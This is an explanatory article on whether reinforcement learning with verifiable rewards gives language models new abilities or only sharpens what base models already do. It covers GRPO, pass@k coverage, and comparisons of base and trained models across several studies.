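# Can reinforcement learning create capabilities absent from the base model?

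## Base models, reinforcement learning and what counts as a new capability

Developers train a large language model, which is a neural network, in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text from the tokens before it. For models meant to do mathematics, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer, much of the later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The gains can be large, and researchers disagree about where they come from. Some think reinforcement learning mostly makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Others think it can build abilities that pre-training never supplied. The answer matters for safety because, if the first group is right, a developer could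 in principle find every dangerous ability by examining the model closely enough before reinforcement learning.

### One round of training

In this debate, the base model is the model just before the reinforcement learning being studied. It has usually had only pre-training, but in many published experiments it has also had supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to predict text, using worked examples.

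Mathematically, a base model is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ by multiplying together the probabilities of the response's tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Asking the model a question draws one sample from this distribution, and asking again may draw a different one. The model's ability on a hard problem is therefore better described by how often it answers correctly than by any single answer, and estimating that rate requires repeated sampling.

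Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. Each complete attempt during training is a rollout. In the simplest scheme, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it, the checker returns a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, and training tries to raise the average reward $J$. The plain policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to move the network's parameters $\theta$:

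$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the probability of response $y$. The formula averages these gradients over the responses the model samples and weights each by its reward, so a response the model never samples contributes nothing.

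Nobody can average over all possible responses, so the training program draws a handful. A popular recipe for doing this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Take the problem of finding the remainder of $7^{100}$ on division by 13, which is 9. The program samples eight rollouts. Two end in 9 and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The group average is 0.25. Each rollout's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus that average: +0.75 for the two correct rollouts and −0.25 for the rest. (GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, which turns these into +1.73 and −0.58.) The update is

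$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

which pushes the probability of the two correct responses up and that of the six wrong ones down. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so a pointless detour inside a correct solution gets the same push as the step that cracked the problem. Working versions also limit how far a single update can go, and many add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one training started from. Then the program moves on to other problems, and the next samples come from the altered model.

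If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0 and the parameters do not change. The plain formula gives the same result because each of its terms has $r=0$. Eight successes are equally uninformative under GRPO, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of the method that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. The all-wrong case is more of a problem because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most need a new line of reasoning supply no signal.

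How often a group contains no successes depends on its size and the model's success rate. The DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 outputs per question. At that size, a problem the model solves 1% of the time yields no success in about 53% of groups, and a problem it solves once in ten thousand attempts yields none in over 99%. Training on easier problems can still change the success rate on a harder one that has never produced a reward, because the network uses the same parameters for every problem. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how far this indirect effect can improve a model.

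All of this assumes an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. A process reward also gives credit for correct intermediate steps. The DeepSeek researchers tried both. In their process version, a second model scores each step, the program normalises the scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores from its own step onward. Eight failed rollouts can then earn different rewards. One that correctly reduces $7^{100}$ to $7^4$ but gets the last multiplication wrong can earn more than one that guesses. The process version did better in their tests, but it needs a reliable judge of steps. The researchers noted that about 20% of the labels were wrong in even a carefully labelled public dataset of step judgements.

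### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual yardstick in this dispute is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. Researchers first used it for computer code, where passing a set of tests settles whether an attempt is right. For a single problem with success rate $p$ and independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@256 is $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. The model will almost always fail a user who asks once, but it will usually succeed for a user who can ask 256 times and has a program to pick out the correct answer.

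In practice nobody knows $p$, and the obvious shortcut of plugging the measured success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased alternative. Draw $n$ samples per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the number $c$ that are correct, and average over problems:

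$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ samples, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct sample. With four samples of which one is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct sample, so the estimate of pass@2 is $1-3/6$, or 0.5. The shortcut gives $1-0.75^2$, or about 0.44.

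Two models with the same average success rate can differ widely when given many attempts. Suppose one model solves each of a hundred problems 1% of the time and another solves one of them every time and the rest never. Both have a pass@1 of 1%, but their pass@256 scores are about 92% and 1%. The data from Chen and colleagues show similar unevenness. Their code-writing model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had a 28.8% success rate, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. Three examples they printed had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%.

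Pass@k depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. One such setting is temperature, which controls how varied a model's choices are. For one small model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Researchers use pass@k at large $k$ to measure coverage, meaning how readily a model produces a correct response under repeated sampling.

### Four meanings of "absent"

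A base model might solve a certain kind of puzzle once in a million attempts, then nine times in ten after reinforcement learning. Whether the training created a new ability depends on whether the base model's rare successes count as already having it.

In the strictest sense, a capability is new only if the base model gave the correct response a probability of exactly zero. This is almost never true, because a language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which returns a positive number for every token, so every finite response has some positive probability. (Common sampling settings do give the least likely tokens a probability of zero, but the sampler does this, not the model.) By this standard, the base model already had the puzzle-solving ability and every other ability that a finite text could display. The standard can't show what reinforcement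 learning contributes because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write out a correct proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a program would need around $10^{500}$ attempts to produce a particular text of a hundred tokens.

Most researchers therefore ask about practical support: the set of responses a model produces within a realistic sampling budget. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to questions, counting a question as within a model's reach if at least one of a fixed number of samples passes the check. By that standard, the answer for the puzzle depends on the budget. A thousand attempts would produce at least one success about 0.1% of the time, and three million attempts about 95% of the time. The budget also mattered when Wu and colleagues tested a base model on a set of dice puzzles.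 It solved none with four attempts per puzzle, 48% with 1,024 and all of them with 8,192. Even 8,192 straight failures would not prove that a model can't solve a problem, since they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as about one in 2,700.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation and creation by which behaviours the base model can reach in practice. They picture the model's distribution as a landscape. Ordinary sampling finds behaviours in basins, while only heavy sampling finds those in tails. Other behaviours lie behind barriers because reaching them takes a run of steps that are each improbable. On their account, making a tail behaviour common is elicitation, even if the benchmark score rises sharply, and bringing a behaviour out from behind a barrier is creation. They accept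 that the borders shift with the model, the sampling method and the amount of compute. "Absent" therefore describes how hard a behaviour is to reach under given conditions, which is a more modest claim than one about what a network can do, but one that researchers can check.

A third meaning concerns the procedure the network has learned. Suppose a network has learned only to add. Given an enormous number of samples, it will print the first twenty digits of a square root correctly, despite having no method for finding square roots. In this sense, whether the base model can already solve the puzzle depends on how it produces its one-in-a-million correct answers. If it works through the puzzle properly on those occasions, it has the procedure but seldom uses it. If it reaches the answer by chance, it lacks the procedure, whatever its success rate. Final answers alone are not enough to distinguish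 these cases. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing hits the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read samples of the reasoning by hand.

Looking inside the network might settle the matter more directly, but the evidence so far is hard to interpret. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 internal features absent from the base model appeared during RLVR. Features are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable kind of text. The paper takes these 13 as evidence of reasoning behaviour built from scratch. The four it describes respond to a template for stating the final answer, to headings such as "Determine the angles", to the phrase "we can write", and to verbs like "test" and "start".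 These could reflect a new way of breaking problems down, but they could equally reflect a new writing style.

The last meaning is that no better prompt would have brought out the ability. If three worked examples in the prompt lift the base model from one success in a million to one in fifty, then poor prompting explained most of the apparent lack of ability. The two groups that compared base and trained models handled prompting differently. Yue and colleagues left out worked examples to avoid influencing the reasoning, and found that base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses but still reached correct ones with enough samples. Wu and colleagues rewrote the format instructions and loosened the answer checker. Their base model had been losing marks for writing a palindrome with spaces between the letters, or for answering "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker accepted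 only the right-hand side, so part of what reinforcement learning teaches is evidently how to format answers.

Prompting is also an imperfect test of whether a base model already has a capability. A prompt can contain the method, or even the solution, in which case the model has learned something from the prompt. Nobody can try every prompt, so failing to find one that works doesn't prove that none exists.

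The base model had the ability to solve the puzzle by the first standard, but lacked it by the second for anyone with an ordinary budget. We can't judge it by the third and fourth standards until someone reads the successful attempts and experiments with the prompt.

### Sharpening and composition

The dispute began with *DeepSeekMath*, in which the researchers compared their reinforcement-trained model with the instruction-tuned model it had started from. The base model here had therefore already been fine-tuned. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. It also improved the majority vote among $K$ answers, but it did not change pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of $K$ answers is correct. The researchers wrote that the training seemed to have made correct answers more likely among those the model already gave, without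 improving its "fundamental capabilities". They suspected this might be partly because they had used only questions from the earlier fine-tuning stage and a plain sampling method.

The question became prominent in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and an experimental companion, R1-Zero, both of which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training, using rewards based on simple rules about correctness and format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover these models, treats the result as a demonstration that reinforcement learning alone can produce reasoning, without human-written reasoning to copy. Comparing R1 with its base model cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of example conversations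 and then alternated supervised and reinforcement stages.

Yue and colleagues argued the sceptical case later in 2025, after finding that base models given enough attempts overtook their trained versions. Their paper is the best-known statement of the sharpening claim, which holds that RLVR makes good responses the model could already produce more likely, and that the resulting abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They limit the claim to current methods and suggest that longer training, better exploration and extended interaction with an environment might overcome this limit.

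An idealised calculation shows what pure sharpening would look like. If training maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from the base distribution $p_0$, the best attainable distribution, as Li and Liu set it out, is

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 0 and 1, every correct response grows by the same factor. If correct responses start with 10% of the probability and the reward multiplies their weight by nine, they end with 50%. Nothing enters the distribution that $p_0$ did not already contain. But the formula sets no limit on how rare a response may be to begin with, so a sharpener that was strong enough, and somehow found the rare successes to reward, could turn one in a million into nine in ten.

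Defenders of the composition claim agree that reinforcement learning works with skills the model already has, but hold that it can combine them into a procedure the model could not previously carry out, which is more than making existing behavior more likely. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) cites an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues as the clearest case. They taught models two functions $f$ and $g$ separately, withheld the combination $f(g(x))$, and found that reinforcement learning could teach it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) make a similar case using Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations, and after reinforcement learning their models succeeded with more numbers and with tree shapes that had not come up in training.

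There is also evidence against the composition claim. In the experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped the model solve longer chains of sub-problems only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, it gave no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

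Qu argues that the answer depends on whether the base model ever produces a complete solution within a feasible budget, and whether it can perform each component skill when it doesn't have to combine them itself. If both are true, reinforcement learning will mostly make solutions the model can already produce more likely. If only the second is true, the model has skills that training could combine, but training may still fail if the model never produces a complete solution to reward. If neither is true, the model probably needs other training first. On this account, much of the disagreement seems to come from different starting conditions. Yue and colleagues mainly tested mathematics and coding problems that their base models could already solve with enough attempts, while Yuan and colleagues built a task around a combination of skills they had deliberately kept out of the earlier training.

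## Comparing base and trained models by repeated sampling

If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, as the sharpening claim holds, a base model given enough attempts should solve everything its trained version solves. Anyone with enough computing power can test this prediction. The DeepSeek researchers had seen signs of it in one model on two mathematics benchmarks, and Yue and colleagues tested it across several model families, training methods and kinds of task.

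### Curves that cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues started from models that had only been pre-trained: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that had applied GRPO to these models, rewarding only correct answers. The comparison also included two trained models known for strong scores on the 2024 AIME, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For programming and for problems involving images, the starting models had already been fine-tuned, because reinforcement learning straight after pre-training tends to be unstable on those tasks.

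The base and trained models received the same prompts and used the same sampling settings. The temperature was 0.6 and top-p was 0.95, so the sampler chose each token from only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Each model generated 128 samples per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

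With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher. As the number of attempts $k$ grew, the base models' scores rose faster and overtook the trained models' somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly two dozen questions, at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO scored far higher than their base models at low $k$ but lower at high $k$. Results on programming and visual problems followed the same pattern.

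Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using 2,000 problems from a collection of olympiad-level mathematics called Omni-MATH and holding back another 821 as a test. These are the percentages solved as training with GRPO went on:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 |
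|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. Part of this looks like ordinary overfitting. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. Over the same 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3 points on the held-out problems, compared with 16 on the training problems, and pass@256 fell more on the held-out problems.

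A comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave a less clear-cut result than the curves. On the held-out problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model, and three of the six algorithms finished slightly above it. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six did, although the base model already solved 96.2%, which left little room for improvement. So the base model generally overtook the published models and those trained for a long time on a small set of problems, but it didn't do so in every run.

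The six algorithms also performed similarly at $k=1$. On the held-out problems, even the best algorithm's pass@1 was 41 points below the base model's pass@256, a difference Yue and colleagues call the sampling efficiency gap. If the base model's coverage is an upper limit for these methods, all six were still far below it.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Take a benchmark with two problems. The base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is the average, 6%. With 256 attempts it is almost certain to solve A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B, so its pass@256 is 99.7%. Suppose training lifts A to 90% and pushes B down to one success in ten thousand:

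| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51.3% |

Training makes the model more than seven times as accurate when a user asks each question once. But for a user who can generate and check 256 answers per question, it reduces coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer, by nearly half.

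Pure sharpening, in the idealised form given earlier, would not produce this result, because it multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor and so should have raised the success rate on B as well. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to the small number of rollouts in real training. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct response. Those groups give no signal, but training on other problems keeps changing the shared parameters. These changes can make the model settle into its usual approach to B before the rare correct approach has been rewarded enough to persist.

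Zhou simplifies this into a threshold. Let $w$ be the base model's success rate on a problem, and suppose that training ends with the model always right if $w$ is at least some value $\tau$ and always wrong if it is lower. The change in that problem's pass@k is then

$$\Delta_k=\begin{cases}(1-w)^k & \text{if } w\ge\tau\\[2pt] -\big[1-(1-w)^k\big] & \text{if } w<\tau\end{cases}$$

With $\tau$ at 5%, problem A gains 0.9 at $k=1$ but almost nothing at $k=256$, because the base model would solve it by then anyway. Problem B loses only 0.02 at $k=1$ but 0.99 at $k=256$. The gains therefore appear at small $k$ and the losses at large $k$. Real training is less abrupt, and the formula describes what happens if a model commits in this way but doesn't prove that it will.

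Zhou also reports that, in experiments, most of the lost problems were ones the base model rarely solved, and that keeping the model close to its base distribution on such problems prevented most of the loss. There are reasons to doubt the figures. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal at both $k=1$ and $k=256$, although Zhou describes a run of 1,000 updates and theirs had reached step 150. The paper also counts about 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones but only about 201 among all problems. The explanation is plausible without these numbers, but they add little support.

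A trained model might also still be able to solve problem B but rarely produce anything other than its most common approach. In that case, pass@256 would have fallen more because the model's answers became less varied than because it lost ability, and sampling with more randomness should reverse the fall. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

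The test rules out the simplest version of the objection, but models with the same token-level entropy may not produce equally varied solutions. Wu and colleagues found that one model's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 after training, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Raising the temperature makes each token choice slightly more random, which may not be enough to recover an approach that the trained model is now very unlikely to start.

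### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model given more attempts is more likely to reach a correct answer by accident. If many of the base model's late successes are lucky, the crossing curves exaggerate its ability. To check this, Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%, and read every solution that ended in the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 hardest problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25.

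For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally answer them without writing out any reasoning. The base model had solved seven hard problems of those remaining. One was too ambiguous to judge, and the base model had a sound solution for five of the other six, compared with four of six for the trained model. These numbers are small, but the programming results support them, because the curves crossed there too and passing a full set of tests by luck is close to impossible.

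Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, came to the opposite conclusion by grading the reasoning automatically. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer) are correct. A language model with 8 billion parameters graded the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. They compared DAPO-32B with the pre-trained Qwen model it started from. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-pass@k at every value of $k$ up to 1,024.

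They also give a reason why rewarding only answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$, and let $p_c$ be the share of rollouts whose reasoning is sound. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a sound rollout is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is always positive, and the corresponding figure for unsound rollouts, $-p_c(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$, is always negative. With $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=0.1$ and a fifth of rollouts sound, the average reward is 0.26. Sound rollouts beat it by 0.64 on average, and unsound ones fall short by 0.16. The argument needs some sound rollouts to begin with, so it explains how good reasoning becomes more common and not how it first arises.

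How strongly the result counts against the crossing depends on the grader's accuracy. Occasionally approving flawed reasoning would not explain the trained model's lead, because the base model produces more lucky answers and would benefit more. If the grader approved 1% of flawed solutions, a problem with 50 lucky answers would have a 39% chance of counting as solved. A more serious possibility is that the grader rejected sound solutions that were messy or abbreviated, which would penalise base models more than a model trained to write clean ones. Even with a perfect grader, a lead that lasts to 1,024 attempts could mean that the base model's sound solutions are rarer than one in a thousand. Training that only makes existing solutions more likely could still produce that lead if its effect were strong enough.

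### Are the trained model's solutions already in the base model?

Yue and colleagues listed the problems each model solved, because the averages in a pass@k curve don't show whether the two models solve the same ones. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In one stretch of about fifty programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

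They then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a given text:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model would have predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean it gave the tokens lower probability. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues drew 16 responses from each model and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own responses, so they were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

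This is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. It comes from only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, most of which are routine. In a 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2, lowering the base model's probability for the token that introduces the decisive idea to one in ten thousand would raise the perplexity only to about 1.21. The base model would then take that step only once in ten thousand attempts, but the difference would be invisible in a plot. Low perplexity shows that the base model gives high probability to most of the tokens in the trained model's response, but it can't show that the base model would have found the solution.

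Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested the idea more directly by sharpening the base model without training it. If reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on responses the model already favours, they reasoned, then sampling the base model in a way that does the same should give similar scores. Their method raises the probability of each complete response to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

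$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=4$, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. The method uses only the model's own probabilities, without a reward or answer checker.

Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a response can open in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete response, with probability 0.4. Opening B leads to three, each with probability 0.2. With $\alpha=2$, the equivalent temperature setting squares each opening's total probability, giving $0.4^2$ against $0.6^2$, so it produces B 69% of the time. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete response, giving $0.4^2$ against $3 \times 0.2^2$, so it produces A 57% of the time. It favours an opening that leads to one likely response over one that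 leads to several less likely ones.

Nobody can calculate the power distribution exactly, because that requires summing over every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the likelihoods the model assigns to the two versions. After ten attempted revisions, it moves to the next block. This uses nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

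On MATH500, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, which is most of the gain from power sampling. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the GRPO training data, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage at large $k$, while GRPO's coverage levelled off.

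For this kind of model and test, most of what GRPO added to single-attempt accuracy was available without any learning, which is good evidence that the gains were sharpening. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do nothing else. The GRPO models had trained only on one set of competition problems, and the test came from the same collection. Base models can solve nearly all of those problems with enough attempts, so a new ability could have added very little.

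### Gains and losses, question by question

Wu and colleagues grouped questions by whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither produced a correct response within a fixed number of attempts, and counted each group instead of plotting a curve. The models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters mostly had between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question, and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. The questions covered mathematics, science, programming, factual knowledge and logic puzzles, but the OLMo model was tested only on mathematics, with 256 attempts per question.

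| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

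Losses outnumber gains in every row. For the ProRL models, the imbalance is much too large to be chance. But two equally able models could easily produce the 16 gains and 23 losses of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, because a question that a model solves about once per sampling budget may be solved in one batch of samples and not in the next.

The result also depends on how many questions the base model leaves unsolved. When it can already solve most of a benchmark, a trained model that loses and gains similar percentages will solve fewer questions in total. The model that ProRL started from could solve 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, which left only 841 for training to add. ProRL's second version lost 6.8% of the questions its starting model could solve and gained 5.7% of those it couldn't. On the mathematics questions alone, it gained a larger share (9 of 136, or 6.6%) than it lost (62 of 1,411, or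 4.4%), but still solved 53 fewer questions.

ProRL is the most important of these models for the dispute because its developers, mostly at the chipmaker Nvidia, built it to test whether longer training would go beyond the base model. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, usually mathematics, and had ended before real exploration could begin. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from R1's written solutions, and trained it for much longer on a wider range of tasks. They reported new patterns of reasoning as well as some loss of coverage. Four people worked on both ProRL and the tally above, so the tally did not come from a rival group.

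Results on individual kinds of puzzle are more mixed than the totals. On a hard version of graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles at the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts both solved all of them, as the sharpening claim predicts. On three other kinds of puzzle, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tried. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. Of the 48 questions that the second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics, so the developers may have been right that the choice of subject matters.

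Whether more training helps depends on how the developers manage it. Wu and colleagues followed another run from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using the DAPO algorithm. On a set of olympiad problems, the trained model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps. By step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, describes a run whose programming scores dropped sharply when the researchers continued with the same settings. The scores recovered after the researchers reset the optimiser and the reference model, a copy that the trained model is penalised for moving away from. ProRL also reset its reference model periodically. The short runs in earlier experiments are a fair reason to doubt a general limit, but extra steps alone often make coverage worse.

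### Problems chosen because the base model fails them

When models already solve almost all of a benchmark, one alternative is to test only on problems that the base model can't solve. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *MATH-Beyond*. They began with 53,682 competition problems and removed those with answers that were awkward to check automatically, since a crude checker might read only the first of several boxed numbers and mark a correct answer wrong. They discarded problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts, took a random portion of the rest, and kept only those on which at least one of two much stronger models reproduced the listed answer. Then they gave 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. At least one model failed to solve 181 of the problems, and all 11 models that the paper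 classes as base models failed to solve 41.

These are not exotic problems. They cover ordinary high-school topics, and their median difficulty for humans, as estimated by another language model, was 4 out of 10. For each trained model, the researchers counted how many of its own base model's failures it could now solve within 1,024 attempts:

| Trained model | Training method | Base model's failures | Now solved |
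|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

The four models trained by reinforcement learning started from models distilled from R1, so the "base" models here had already been trained beyond pre-training. With the extra training behind its second version, ProRL solved two more problems. Skywork did best, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this is because its training used a higher temperature and actively kept entropy up, which would have made unusual attempts more common.

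Even these modest numbers may overstate expansion. If the base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts in a batch, which would put the problem in the test. The unchanged base model would then have a 40% chance of solving it in a fresh batch. The test counts every problem the trained model solves as expansion, without subtracting those the base model might have solved in another batch. The test also can't detect lost coverage, because it includes only problems the base model failed to solve. A trained model could solve a fifth of these problems and still solve fewer problems overall than the base model.

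### Learning from a stronger model

The two Qwen3 models in the table learned by distillation, a kind of supervised fine-tuning in which a model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues had already compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version fine-tuned on R1's solutions, and the distilled version's pass@k was well above the original's at every k tested. They concluded that distillation, unlike RLVR, brings in new patterns of reasoning from the teacher.

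Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by applying supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the same base model with the same set of problems. On Minerva, the reinforcement-trained model did better with one attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. But with 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-trained model 55.2%. Fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

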